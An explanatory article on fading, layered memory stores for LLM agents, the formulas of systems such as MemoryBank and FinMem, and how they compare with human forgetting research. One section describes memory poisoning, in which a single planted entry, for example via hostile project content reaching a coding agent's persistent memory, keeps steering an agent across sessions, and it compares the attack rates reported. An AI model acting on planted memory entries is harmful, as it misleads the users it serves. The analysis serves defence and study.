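# Forgetting in LLM agents: whether decaying, layered memory suppresses outdated and planted information, and what human memory research predicts

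## What is a fading, layered memory, and what can go wrong in it?

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, for tasks such as answering mail, searching files or writing code. Many agents have a memory, which is a store of short text entries kept outside the model and searched by a program when a new request comes in. In some designs the entries lose weight as they age, faster in some layers of the store than in others. The designers took the idea from psychology, particularly the forgetting curve that Hermann Ebbinghaus drew in the 1880s after experiments on himself. A store that fades should be less cluttered than one that keeps everything. It is less clear whether fading also makes the agent act less often on outdated facts, or on false ones that somebody planted.

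The model needs an outside store because on its own it carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Once training has fixed its internal weights, it works only from those weights and the text in front of it, the prompt. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of memory in brains and in agents, calls such models "natively stateless". *A Survey on the Memory Mechanism of Large Language Model based Agents* (Zhang, Bo and colleagues, 2024) calls memory the component that makes an agent truly an agent. The largest models now accept prompts of millions of tokens (word fragments), so one remedy would be to put the whole history into every prompt, but Liang and colleagues point out that such long prompts take a lot of computation to process and that models tend to neglect the middle. A long history can also make answers vaguer. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes a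 simulated town whose inhabitants were controlled by a language model. When a character who worked in a café was asked what she was passionate about, the answer based on a summary of all her experiences was about event collaborations and cleanliness, while the answer based on a few well-chosen records was about making people feel welcome.

### One entry in four steps

A user named Lena might mention to her LLM personal assistant that she works at a firm called Brandt. The agent writes a memory entry about this, keeps it, retrieves it and uses it. Liang and colleagues call these four steps extraction, updating, retrieval and utilization.

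The model itself usually writes the memory entry, condensing the remark to something like "Lena works at Brandt". *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four occasions when an agent saves an entry. Someone tells it to remember something; it follows a standing instruction to save whatever looks relevant; it summarizes a conversation that has grown too long; or it finishes a task and saves the steps as a procedure for next time. On the last three occasions, an entry can be saved without anyone asking for it specifically.

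The entry then stays in the store with its date and often the date the agent last looked it up. Some weeks later Lena asks how to claim back a train fare. A second, smaller model (an embedding model) turns her question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, as it has already done for every entry. The program compares the lists and picks the few entries closest to the question. The note about Brandt shares hardly any words with her question, but it is close enough in meaning to come up. *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of the drawbacks of defences for agent memory, observes that retrieval selects entries by similarity without checking whether they can be trusted, so a convincing false entry can rank as high as a genuine one.

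Finally, the program pastes the entry into the prompt and the model uses it to answer, in this case by directing Lena to Brandt's expense form. The model could also have answered without using the entry. Retrieving an entry and using it are separate events, and much of the evidence on fading depends on distinguishing them.

Of the two agents that Dash and colleagues tested, OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool, while HERMES loads its saved memory into the prompt at the start of every session. A rule that ranks old entries lower in search results would have no effect in an agent that, like HERMES, loads its memory without searching.

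### Decay, reinforcement, layers and provenance

Decay is a rule that lowers an entry's weight as time passes. Its use in LLM agents goes back to two systems from 2023, both built on models that are now long out of date. In *Generative Agents* each of the town's 25 characters kept a running list of observations, and the program scored every item on the list whenever the character had to act:

score = recency + importance + relevance

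The program rescaled each of the three parts to run from 0 to 1 and weighted them equally. Relevance measured how close an entry's meaning was to the current situation. Importance was a score out of ten that the model gave once, when it wrote the entry. Tidying a room got 2, and asking a crush on a date got 8. Recency was multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of game time since the entry was last retrieved, so before rescaling it fell to 89 percent of its starting value after a day and 43 percent after a week. The program put as many of the highest-scoring entries into the prompt as would fit, and it deleted nothing. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), which surveys later designs, reports that most retrieval-based memories still score their entries this way.

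The forgetting curve came in a month later, with Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*. They gave each entry a retention value

R = e^(−t/S)

where t is the time since the agent learned or last recalled the entry and S is its stability, the constant that sets how slowly it fades. The lower R falls, the likelier the entry is to drop out. S starts at 1. Each time the entry comes up in conversation S rises by 1 and t goes back to zero. If t counts days, a note about Lena's employer that never comes up is down to 5 percent after three days. Had it come up once, it would stand at 22 percent three days after that, and had it come up five times, at 61 percent. Strengthening an entry in this way, because the agent retrieved it or judged it important, is reinforcement. The town had a milder version, since there too a retrieval restarted the clock.

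The town's builders wanted believable characters, and Zhong and colleagues wanted a companion chatbot that felt more natural. Neither group designed its system to protect against wrong information. Zhong and colleagues called their forgetting rule "exploratory and highly simplified". In their main quantitative test, they asked the chatbot 194 questions about ten days of simulated conversation to see whether it recalled the right things.

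A layer is a part of the store with its own decay rate. An agent might put Lena's lunch plans in a layer where entries fade within days, and her employer in one where they fade over months. A rule might then move an entry to the slower layer if the agent keeps retrieving it. The stock-trading agent FinMem sorts its notes in a similar way.

Provenance is a stored record of where an entry came from. The note about Brandt could be labelled "Lena said so on 3 March" or "from an attachment to an email". Without a label, notes from these two sources look identical in the store, and Dash and colleagues report that current systems have no robust way of tracking the difference.

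### Two ways for an entry to be wrong

In September Lena leaves Brandt for another firm. The agent's old note was true when written but is now false, which makes it a stale entry. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 post about ChatGPT's memory, gives the example of a user who asks for dinner tips on a trip to Singapore, flies home, and later asks for a take-out place that is still open. The user gets a list of restaurants in Singapore. Keeping everything makes such errors more likely. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) compared ten memory systems and found that those that kept every exchange lost few facts but tended to answer with outdated versions. Systems that rewrote their memory to stay within a size limit had the opposite problem and lost facts that had never changed.

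Now suppose Lena never moved, and an attacker got the assistant to store the name of a firm she has never worked for. That name is a planted entry, and the attack is called memory poisoning. An ordinary attempt to trick a model through its prompt needs the hostile text to be present every time, but poisoning, as Dash and colleagues stress, takes only one successful write, because the agent itself brings the text back in later sessions. OWASP (2025), which publishes widely used lists of software security risks, included "Memory & Context Poisoning" in its top ten for agent systems, compiled with more than 100 experts. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of that entry describes how researchers at Cisco showed that hostile content from a software project could reach the persistent memory of the coding agent Claude Code and keep influencing its behaviour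 across sessions, other projects and reboots. Anthropic, which makes the agent, has since closed that route.

*MemSecBench* (2026), a test suite for poisoned memories, classifies the two problems separately. An agent fails on "temporal validity" if it treats expired information as current, and on provenance if it lets an untrusted source override a better one, whether or not the content is accurate.

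An age-based rule uses only dates and retrieval counts, which may differ between outdated and planted entries. An outdated entry is usually old by the time it does harm, so decay should have weakened it. But an assistant often looks up facts such as a user's employer, and under both 2023 schemes each lookup restarts the decay. A planted entry may be only minutes old, and at that age the formulas give it full weight. Decay could still weaken it if it is planted in March and the question that would retrieve it doesn't come until June. Decay also affects true facts, so one that seldom comes up, such as an allergy, fades as fast as a false one. All of this is inferred from the formulas and doesn't establish how real agents behave.

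### Where fading can act

Deletion is the crudest form of fading. GitHub (2026) announced that entries in the memory of its coding assistant Copilot expire after 28 days "to prevent stale information". According to the GitHub documentation, the limit applies to unused entries, and the timer may restart when Copilot checks an entry against the current code and uses it. Once Copilot deletes an entry, the later steps can no longer use it, whether it was stale or still true.

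A gentler form of forgetting keeps the entry in the store but ranks it lower in searches. The simulated town worked this way. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT is smarter now that it's learned to forget*, so did ChatGPT after an update in October 2025, which moved topics that a user stops mentioning down the list without deleting them. How far an entry drops depends on the scores of the other entries. In the three-part score above, an old entry with the maximum relevance and importance gets 2 points even if its recency is zero. It still ranks above a brand-new entry that gets 1 for recency and 0.4 each for relevance and importance, a total of 1.8.

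The last place where fading can happen is the reader, the model that receives the retrieved text. The program can supply an entry with its date or a low confidence mark and let the model decide how much to discount it. Models may not do this reliably. *STALE* (2026) tested agents on 400 scenarios in which new information implicitly invalidated an old memory, and found that a model could recognise a memory as outdated and still fail to apply the updated fact.

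OpenAI's newer memory system rewrites entries in the background instead of fading them, so "You're going to Singapore in July" later becomes a statement about a past trip. The entry's weight doesn't need to drop, because its text is now correct.

### Counting successful attacks

Studies of poisoning often report two rates. The attack success rate is the share of test queries on which the agent gives the answer, or takes the action, that the attacker wanted. The injection success rate is the share of attempts in which the planted content enters the agent's memory. The injection rate can be much higher than the attack rate. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports tests, some of them on the 2024 model GPT-4o-mini, in which a successful attack made the agent use the wrong patient's ID. With a Llama model, every injection succeeded, but only 53 percent of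 the attacks did. When the agent retrieved only three memories per query, about 99 percent of the injections succeeded, but almost none changed the answer.

Authors also use the same words for different things. Dash and colleagues use "attack success rate" to mean the share of attempts that end up in the store, which most others would call injection. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) and *MIND* (2026), a paper on a defence, divide the process into more steps.

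| What happens | Dash and colleagues | *Hidden in Memory* | *MIND* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted content enters the store | attack success rate | injection rate | injection success rate |
| The agent retrieves it | no separate figure | retrieval rate | ASR-r |
| It changes what the agent does | retrieval success rate, over stored entries | adversarial usage rate, over retrieved entries | ASR-a, over retrieved entries |
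| The final answer is wrong | no separate figure | no separate figure | ASR-t |

The last measure in the table is a loose one, since it counts any wrong answer, including those the attacker did not ask for.

An attempt to plant an entry in memory does harm only if the entry is stored and then influences a later session, so the rates for these two steps have to be multiplied. On HERMES, Dash and colleagues found that 67 percent of attempts reached the store and 65 percent of the stored entries influenced a later session. On OpenClaw the figures were 34 and 17 percent. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives about 43 percent of attempts for HERMES and 5 percent for OpenClaw, a far wider gap than the storage rates alone suggest. Decay acts only on entries already in the store, so it can protect against a planted entry only by lowering the rates of retrieval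 and use.

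## How does such a store decide what to keep?

The program that runs a decaying store decides whether each entry ranks high enough to go into the prompt and whether to delete it. Yu, Li and colleagues (2023) published formulas for both decisions in *FINMEM*, their paper on the stock-trading agent of the same name. They started from the simulated town's three-part score, but changed it because the town's memories were in a single list that faded at a single rate, while financial documents go out of date at very different speeds.

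### FinMem's three layers

A language model condenses each incoming document into short notes, and the program files them by document type. Notes on daily news go into the shallow layer, notes on a company's quarterly reports into the intermediate layer, and notes on its annual reports into the deep layer. The deep layer also stores the agent's daily summaries of its recent trades, the reasons for them, and its returns, called "extended reflections".

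On each trading day the agent has to buy, sell or hold one stock. The program scores every note in each layer with the town's sum of recency, relevance and importance. Relevance works as it did there, but recency follows the forgetting curve:

recency = e^(−d/Q)

Here d is the note's age in days and Q is its stability, which is 14 in the shallow layer, 90 in the intermediate layer and 365 in the deep layer. A two-week-old news item in the shallow layer therefore has the same recency, 0.37, as a year-old annual report in the deep layer. All notes in a FinMem layer have the same stability, whereas in MemoryBank an entry's stability grew each time it was recalled.

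Importance fades too, by a different formula:

importance = v × a^d

The daily factor a is 0.9 in the shallow layer, 0.967 in the intermediate layer and 0.988 in the deep layer. The program draws the starting value v at random from 40, 60 and 80. In each layer 80 percent of notes start at the same value, which is 40 in the shallow layer, 60 in the intermediate layer and 80 in the deep layer. The town's designers had a model rate how much each event mattered, but FinMem's published formula gives a note about a bankruptcy the same odds of a high value as a note about a new paint colour from the same day's news.

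If any part of the score exceeds 1, the program scales it to between 0 and 1. It then takes the five highest-scoring notes from each layer, so the model gets up to 15. An old annual report therefore competes for a place in the prompt only with other deep notes, not with fresh news.

With each decision, the model reports which notes influenced it most, and reinforcement depends on these reports. A note judged pivotal for investment success gets 5 extra points of importance. Once the note qualifies for promotion, the program moves it to the next deeper layer and resets its recency to 1.0. Yu and colleagues do not give the threshold for promotion.

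### When FinMem deletes an unused note

The program purges a note when its recency falls below 0.05 or its importance, before scaling, falls below 5. Both dates follow from the formulas. Recency reaches 0.05 when d = Q × ln 20, or about three times Q. Importance reaches 5 when d = ln(v/5) / −ln(a). For a note that the agent never uses, this gives the following ages in days:

| Layer | Importance rule, v = 40 | v = 60 | v = 80 | Recency rule | Age stated in the paper |
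|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 20 | 24 | 26 | 42 | 30 |
| Intermediate | 62 | 74 | 83 | 270 | 90 |
| Deep | 172 | 206 | 230 | 1,093 | 365 |

The importance rule always deletes an unused note before the recency rule would. Given the probabilities for v, an unused note lasts an average of 21 days in the shallow layer, 75 in the intermediate layer and 223 in the deep layer.

These ages don't match those in the paper by Yu and colleagues, which states that the constants bring importance down to the threshold after 30, 90 and 365 days. No permitted starting value produces those numbers. A note that starts at 80 has 3.4 points left after 30 days in the shallow layer, 3.9 after 90 days in the intermediate layer and 1.0 after a year in the deep layer. A starting value of 100 would give 28, 89 and 248 days. Counting age in trading days (about 252 a year) would give a note that starts at 40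 roughly 29, 90 and 249 calendar days. Both readings come close to the first two figures but fall far short of 365. To last a year in the deep layer, a note would have to start at about 410.

The journal version of *FINMEM* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) kept both the constants and the three stated ages. *INVESTORBENCH* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024), which tests 13 language models as trading agents, reused FinMem's memory and repeated the same ages.

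The difference matters for notes that are still current. Under the formula, an unused note on a company's annual report disappears at least four months before the next report arrives. For example, a training run that ended on 10 February included Tesla's 2022 filing, and the main trading test began 238 days later, on 6 October. By then the program would have purged every note on the filing that the agent had not reinforced, although some might barely have survived if age counted in trading days. The agent may well have reinforced some of the notes, because it consulted its deep layer throughout training.

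A bonus extends a note's life more the later it comes. Five points add about one day to the life of a new shallow note that started at 40. They double the score of a note about to be deleted, which gives it about 7 more days in the shallow layer, 21 in the intermediate layer and 57 in the deep one. A bonus every six days would keep a shallow note indefinitely, and one every eight weeks would do the same for a deep note. This assumes that the extra points fade along with the rest, which the published formulas don't specify. If they don't fade, a single bonus keeps the note's importance from ever falling below 5, and only the much slower recency rule can delete it.

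Promotion to a deeper layer has a larger effect. A note with 20 importance points left lasts another 13 days in the shallow layer, 41 in the intermediate layer and 115 in the deep layer. It lasts longer after promotion because its importance fades more slowly. Promotion also resets the note's recency, which mainly raises its ranking.

The agent's reflections start in the deep layer, so they don't need promotion. An unused news item is gone within four weeks, but a reflection that the agent wrote with that item in its prompt can last for more than seven months. If the news was wrong, deleting it does not correct the reflection. This is an inference from the design, and Yu and colleagues did not test it.

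### What the trading tests measured

Yu and colleagues tested whether FinMem made money by having it trade five stocks in a simulation on historical data from October 2022 to April 2023, using the now outdated model GPT-4-Turbo. On Tesla it returned 61.8 percent, while buying and holding the stock lost 18.6 percent. On Netflix it returned 36.4 percent, slightly more than the 35.5 percent from buying and holding. For each stock, they ran the agent with three risk settings and reported the one that earned the most during the test, which biases the reported returns upward.

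One comparison comes close to testing the layers. Yu and colleagues adapted the simulated town's agent, which keeps its memories in a single list, to trading, and it returned 13.5 percent on Tesla. But that agent also could not switch between cautious and bold trading as its returns changed, as FinMem does. In a separate test on Tesla, from June to December 2022, FinMem returned 54.7 percent with switching, but lost 12.5 percent when always cautious and 19.4 percent when always bold. Switching alone could therefore explain the whole gap between FinMem and the town's agent.

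The other ablations, which changed one component at a time, varied the model and the number of notes retrieved. Across models, returns on Tesla ranged from a loss of 52.7 percent with Llama 2 to a gain of 62.6 percent with GPT-4. The agent returned 52.1 percent with one note from each layer, 29.4 percent with three, 54.7 percent with five and 79.4 percent with ten. Yu and colleagues never switched off the decay, merged the layers or suspended the purge, so their results can't show what any of these contributes. They also never gave the agent an outdated note with a known replacement, or a false note that they had planted. Trading returns are a poor substitute for such a test, because an agent can profit from a decision based on a false note.

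FinMem's returns have not held up well. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, ran it again over the same six months, though with different models, so this was not an exact repetition. On Tesla it returned 19.9 percent with GPT-4o-mini and 5.3 percent with GPT-4o. On Amazon, where the original paper reported a gain of 4.9 percent, it gained 2.8 percent with GPT-4o-mini and lost 20.1 percent with GPT-4o. In tests over two decades and more than 100 stocks, the advantages that earlier studies had reported for LLM trading strategies shrank considerably.

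### Fading that depends on each entry's history

Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory V3.3*, describes a memory for coding agents that runs on the user's own computer. Retention follows the same curve as in MemoryBank, R = e^(−t/S), but the stability S is a weighted sum of four things:

S = A × log(1 + uses) + B × importance + C × confirmations + D × emotional salience

Importance and emotional salience run from 0 to 1, and S can't fall below a set minimum. Because of the logarithm, each use adds less to S than the one before, whereas in MemoryBank every recall added the same amount. With A at 2, the value Bhardwaj used, 30 uses contribute 6.9 to S and 300 uses contribute 11.4.

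The value of R then puts each entry into one of five states. Bhardwaj simulated 170 facts over 30 days. Some were used daily, some every third day and some only once, and the frequently used facts also had higher importance and more confirmations. The average values of S were 11.28, 6.67 and 1.69, and the half-lives he reports show that the unit is hours. The formula then gives these times since the last use:

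| State | R | Used daily | Used every third day | Used once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | above 0.8 | up to 2.5 hours | up to 1.5 hours | up to 0.4 hours |
| Warm | 0.5 to 0.8 | up to 7.8 hours | up to 4.6 hours | up to 1.2 hours |
| Cold | 0.2 to 0.5 | up to 18 hours | up to 11 hours | up to 2.7 hours |
| Archive | 0.05 to 0.2 | up to 34 hours | up to 20 hours | up to 5 hours |
| Forgotten | 0.05 or less | after 34 hours | after 20 hours | after 5 hours |

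This is very fast. If a developer uses a fact every working day and stops at five on Friday afternoon, the fact counts as forgotten before three on Sunday morning. A fact used every third day counts as forgotten about two days before its next use. FinMem has the same cut-off of 0.05 for recency, but even its shallow layer takes 42 days to reach it.

An entry's state is also meant to control how precisely the program stores its embedding, the numbers that the search compares. An active entry gets 32 bits per number, a warm one 8, a cold one 4 and an archived one 2. Coarser numbers make an entry harder to match with a question. When Bhardwaj compressed half of a store in this way, searches returned on average 68 percent of the ten entries they had found before. The current release, however, keeps every embedding at full precision by default.

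The program also keeps a trust score between 0 and 1 for each agent that writes to the store, and entries from an agent with a score of 0 fade three times as fast. A fact used daily would count as forgotten after 11 hours instead of 34. The score belongs to the agent that created the entry, so a false statement that a trusted agent copies from a web page still fades slowly.

Bhardwaj's main result for the forgetting rule is that S was 6.7 times as high for facts used daily as for those used once. This confirms that the program responds to use, as the formula guarantees. None of the simulated facts were false or became outdated, so the simulation didn't test whether the rule removes such facts. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, version 3.3 scored 70.4 percent, while its predecessor, which had no forgetting rule, scored 74.8 percent. Bhardwaj attributes the drop to other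 changes in the search, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of forgetting.

Commercial products can be simpler. Mem0, a memory service for agents, offers an optional rule that depends only on when the agent used an entry. Mem0's release notes, *Platform* (2026), date the rule to 4 May 2026. Mem0 keeps up to 20 of an entry's most recent access times and uses them to scale its search score by a factor between 0.3 and 1.5, but never removes the entry from the results. If the factor simply multiplies the relevance score, an old entry that matches strongly can rank below a recent one that matches weakly, although Mem0 promises that strong matches still win. A perfect match at the lowest factor scores 0.3, and an entry used today, with a factor of 1.5, needs a relevance of just over 0.2 to rank above it.

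### What the rules take into account

FinMem, SuperLocalMemory, Mem0 and the two systems from 2023 together use nine kinds of input to rank entries or decide how long to keep them, and a false entry can score well on all nine.

| Input | Used by | How a false entry can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Time since it was written or last used | All five | It is new, or the agent has just looked it up |
| Number or dates of past uses | MemoryBank, SuperLocalMemory, Mem0 | It answers a common question |
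| Similarity to the current request | All five | It is on the right topic |
| Importance | The simulated town, FinMem, SuperLocalMemory | It would matter if it were true, or in FinMem it had a lucky draw |
| Layer, chosen by type of document | FinMem | It comes from an annual report |
| Judged influence on a decision | FinMem | The model relied on it |
| Number of confirmations | SuperLocalMemory | It was true for a long time, or people repeat it |
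| Emotional salience | SuperLocalMemory | It is upsetting |
| Trust in the agent that stored it | SuperLocalMemory | A trusted agent copied it from elsewhere |

None of these inputs measures whether an entry is true. Some may correlate with truth, and age should help with facts that change on a regular schedule. But most record what happened to the entry inside the system, and an outsider who can get the agent to look something up can change them.

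FinMem's judgement of influence comes closest to checking notes against real events. During training, the model is told whether the price rose or fell the next day and picks out the notes that explain the movement. But a false takeover rumour can precede a price rise as easily as a true report can, and the rumour would then gain 5 points. Comparing the rumour with other sources would be a more direct check. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 15 published trading agents and found none whose designers described both recording where a signal came from and checking the signal against other sources before acting on it.

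Confirmations have a different weakness. They accumulate while a fact is true and remain after it stops being true. Suppose Lena's assistant ran on SuperLocalMemory, and she had confirmed six times that she worked at Brandt before mentioning her new firm once in September. A question in October that brings up both entries restarts decay for both, and from then on the old entry fades more slowly because its S is larger. A separate step can replace an old entry when a new one arrives, but if it misses the contradiction, the retention rule favours the Brandt entry.

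## How do people forget, and do the agents' formulas follow it?

Designers of memory systems that fade usually present the formula R = e^(−t/S) as Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve. Zhong and colleagues describe it that way in their paper on MemoryBank, and Yu and colleagues write that FinMem's recency score follows the same curve. But Ebbinghaus fitted two equations to his results, and neither was an exponential. Finotelli and Eustache (2023), in *Mathematical modeling of human memory*, trace the formula to a 1995 paper by Wozniak and colleagues. An exponential falls by the same fraction every day. In human forgetting, that fraction is large at first and then shrinks, so the two curves differ most for old memories.

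### What Ebbinghaus measured

Ebbinghaus's *Memory* (1885) reports 163 tests that he ran on himself in 1879 and 1880. In most of them, he learned eight rows of 13 nonsense syllables each, until he could recite every row twice without a mistake. After a delay of between 20 minutes and 31 days, he relearned the same rows to the same standard. He measured savings, the share of the original learning time that he no longer needed. If the rows took him 1,000 seconds to learn and 600 to relearn, he had saved 40 percent. After a month he still saved 21 percent, but this doesn't mean that he could recite a fifth of the syllables, because relearning can be faster even when a memory is too weak to recall.

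Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, repeated the experiment with Dros, then 22, as the only subject. He spent about 70 hours over 75 days learning and relearning 69 lists of Dutch-sounding syllables, about ten for each delay. They compared his results with those of Ebbinghaus and of Mack and Seitz, the two subjects of a little-known German replication from 1991. The savings, in percent, were:

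| Delay | Ebbinghaus | Mack | Seitz | Dros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58 | 54 | 44 | 47 |
| 1 hour | 44 | 43 | 33 | 37 |
| 9 hours | 36 | 29 | 27 | 28 |
| 1 day | 34 | 32 | 27 | 32 |
| 2 days | 28 | 37 | 29 | 23 |
| 6 days | 25 | 31 | 21 | 17 |
| 31 days | 21 | 26 | 20 | 4 |

All four people lost more in the first 20 minutes than in the rest of the month. Dros is the outlier at 31 days, when he saved 4 percent. His figures count repetitions saved. Measured by time, he saved 9 percent. He had also learned all the lists for that delay near the start of the experiment, when he learned fastest and so had less time to save.

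Ebbinghaus summarised his own results with the equation

savings = 100k / ((log t)^c + k)

where t is the delay in minutes, the logarithm has base 10, k is 1.84 and c is 1.25. It gives 57 percent after 20 minutes and 21 percent after 31 days, very close to what he measured. He called it a shorthand for results found only once, and said he didn't know whether it would hold for other people.

### What an exponential predicts after a month

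Suppose someone had only Ebbinghaus's results from the first day and wanted to predict the rest. One candidate is an exponential whose starting level is free to vary. Another is a power function, in which savings are proportional to the delay raised to a fixed negative power. Fitting both to the logarithms of his first four values gives these predictions, in percent:

| Delay | Measured | Power function | Exponential |
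|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58 | 55 | 49 |
| 1 hour | 44 | 47 | 48 |
| 9 hours | 36 | 37 | 42 |
| 1 day | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| 2 days | 28 | 30 | 21 |
| 6 days | 25 | 26 | 4 |
| 31 days | 21 | 21 | 0.00008 |

The exponential function predicts almost no retention after a month. Even when extrapolated from the flattest part of the first day, between nine hours and one day, it predicts only 2 percent. The power function predicts the last value almost exactly.

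No single value of the stability S makes R = e^(−t/S) fit Ebbinghaus's data. S must be 35 minutes to match his 20-minute value, 22 hours to match his one-day value, and 20 days to match his 31-day value. *ZenBrain* (2026) describes a seven-layer agent memory and includes a simulation of 1,000 stored facts over 30 days. Under the strategy labelled "pure Ebbinghaus", retrievability fell to 0 percent by day 7. Ebbinghaus's savings were still 25 percent after six days, although savings are a different measure from retrievability.

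Murre and Dros fitted a single exponential to all four people's results, and it did far worse than the other equations on every set. Yu and colleagues cite Murre and Dros's paper for FinMem's exponential recency score.

Two exponentials with different stabilities fit the data much better. Murre and Dros tested a model in which a memory fades quickly in one store while its contents pass steadily into a second store, where they fade slowly. They identify the stores with two brain regions, the hippocampus and the neocortex. The fitted stabilities for Ebbinghaus's data are about 52 minutes and 65 days. The model resembles a layered agent memory, except that every memory moves to the slower store, whereas FinMem promotes only some notes. The good fit is weak evidence for two stores, because the model has four adjustable constants and each person supplied only seven values. On a score that penalises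 extra constants, the model beat the power function by less than the margin Murre and Dros consider meaningful.

The human curve also has a bump at about one day. Ebbinghaus lost about 2 points between nine hours and one day, but 6 points over the following day. He distrusted the one-day value, but got almost the same figure when he tested that delay again in 1883 and 1884. Mack and Dros saved more after a day than after nine hours, which no steadily falling formula can reproduce. When Murre and Dros added a constant boost for delays of a day or longer, the power function fitted better on average, though again by less than their margin. The boost was 13 points for Mack but only 1 for Dros. Sleep is the likely cause, but this experiment can't show that because nobody varied whether the subjects slept.

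### Older memories fade more slowly

Other kinds of memory give similar curves. Wixted and Ebbesen (1991), in *On the Form of Forgetting*, tested how well people recalled words and recognized faces, and how well pigeons remembered a sample they had just seen. In all three experiments, a power function described forgetting better than five alternatives, including an exponential.

A power function also agrees with Jost's 1897 observation that, of two equally strong memories, the older one fades more slowly. Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, fitted a power function with an exponent of −0.126 to all of Ebbinghaus's values. If a one-day-old memory and a 30-day-old memory both follow that function, then after another 30 days the younger one keeps 65 percent of its present strength and the older one 92 percent. If both followed an exponential with the same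 stability, they would lose the same share. Georgiou, Katkov and Tsodyks, in *Retroactive Interference Model of Power-Law Forgetting*, explain that under an exponential, a memory's chance of being lost at any moment doesn't depend on its age, while under a power function it is inversely proportional to age.

FinMem's importance score doesn't fit Jost's law, under which the older of two equally strong memories fades more slowly. A shallow note that starts at 80 points falls to 40 in six or seven days. If a new note then enters the same layer with 40 points, the two fade at the same rate from then on. MemoryBank can fit the law, because an older entry with the same retention as a newer one must have a larger S. But its S is larger because the chatbot recalled it more often, so age itself doesn't slow forgetting.

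A serious objection to the power function is that an average of many exponentials with different stabilities can look like one, even if no individual memory follows it. Suppose half of a person's memories have a stability of one day and the other half 30 days. The average falls by 33 percent during the first day but by only 3 percent of its remaining value during the eleventh. The decline slows because almost all the fast-fading memories are gone by then, even though each memory still fades at its original rate. Murre and Dros point out that Ebbinghaus's curve is such an average. In Dros's data, the first two and last three syllables of a row were much easier to learn than those in the middle.

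If this objection is right, an exponential could still be correct for each memory, provided that stabilities vary widely. FinMem's layers and MemoryBank's use-dependent stability produce such variation, though nobody chose the values to match human data. The exact curve remains unsettled. *Influence of degree of learning on rate of forgetting of tonal sequences* (Rivera-Lares, Baddeley and Della Sala, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 916 datasets in which even the power function did poorly. It also describes a study by Bahrick of 773 people who had learned Spanish at school. They forgot quickly for three to six years, then very little for decades. They generally retained what they still knew after about 30 years for more than 50 years.

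*FadeMem* (2026), another agent memory, departs from a plain exponential by raising time to a power:

strength = starting strength × e^(−λ × t^β)

Here λ sets the speed of fading and is smaller for important entries, and β is 0.8 in the long-term layer and 1.2 in the short-term layer. *FadeMem* calls these curves consistent with Ebbinghaus's. But if importance stays constant, the proportional rate of loss between day 1 and day 32 doubles in the short-term layer, because β is above 1, and halves in the long-term layer. Under a power function, it would fall to one thirty-second of its day 1 value. Starting from a strength of 1, the formula would pass through Ebbinghaus's first and last values only if β were about 0.14.

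### Rehearsal, depth and repetition

The idea of separate stores comes from a model by Atkinson and Shiffrin (1968), in *Human Memory*. The model has a sensory register, which very briefly holds what the senses take in, a short-term store, and a long-term store. Attention selects what moves from the register to the short-term store. Finotelli and Eustache explain that information lasts there for up to about 30 seconds unless the person rehearses it, for instance by repeating a phone number. Rehearsal keeps the information in the short-term store and is also how it enters the long-term store.

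FinMem's promotion of influential notes works somewhat like rehearsal, but an annual report goes straight into the deep layer without any repetition. Yu and colleagues cite a different theory for the layers, "levels of processing", which Craik and Lockhart proposed in 1972 as an alternative to models with several memory stores. Craik and Lockhart held that people remember an item for longer if they analysed it more deeply when they encountered it. Noticing that a word is in capitals is shallow processing, noticing what it rhymes with is deeper, and judging whether it makes sense in a sentence is deeper still.

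FinMem borrowed the words "shallow" and "deep" but uses them for types of document, not for how thoroughly a document is analysed. Craik and Lockhart's 1972 theory predicts that someone will remember a news story they think through carefully for longer than an annual report they skim. FinMem gives the annual report the larger stability however carefully each is read. The three-layer design may suit financial documents, but the theory doesn't support sorting them this way.

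Most of the agents' formulas also assume that repetition slows forgetting, which is uncertain. In each of two experiments, Rivera-Lares and colleagues had 60 students listen to 30 short piano clips, either once or twice. They tested recognition immediately, after an hour and after a day, with different clips each time. Students who heard the clips twice recognised more of them at first, but there was no evidence that they forgot at a different rate. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference, and the experiments ended after one day.

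The answer also depends on how one measures forgetting. If one group goes from eight remembered items to six and another from four to two, both have lost two items, which Rivera-Lares and colleagues count as equal forgetting. But the first group has lost 25 percent of its items and the second 50 percent. The agents' formulas use proportions, so they would give the first group a higher stability value.

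People also remember better after a long delay if the repetitions were spread out, and after a short delay if they were close together. Psychologists call this the spacing effect. Bhardwaj uses the term for the diminishing returns in SuperLocalMemory's formula, but that formula, like MemoryBank's, counts uses and ignores the gaps between them. Ten lookups in one minute therefore raise stability as much as ten lookups over ten months. *FadeMem* comes closer to the human effect because it gives less reinforcement after many recent accesses.

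### Does time cause forgetting, or do other memories?

All these formulas use elapsed time, but psychologists disagree about whether time itself causes forgetting. Some think a memory decays even if nothing else happens, while others think similar memories interfere with it. Ebbinghaus described the idea that later impressions cover earlier ones, and attributed it to Aristotle. The two explanations are hard to separate in daily life, because more time usually brings more new experiences.

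Dros learned 23 to 33 other lists between learning a list and relearning it a month later. The number of lists explained only about 8 percent of the variation in his savings at that delay, but this doesn't rule out interference, because every interval contained many lists. Murre and Dros say that their design could not separate the lists from the passage of time. The time he took to learn a new list also rose by an average of 2.7 seconds per day during the experiment. Interference from earlier lists or fatigue could explain this increase.

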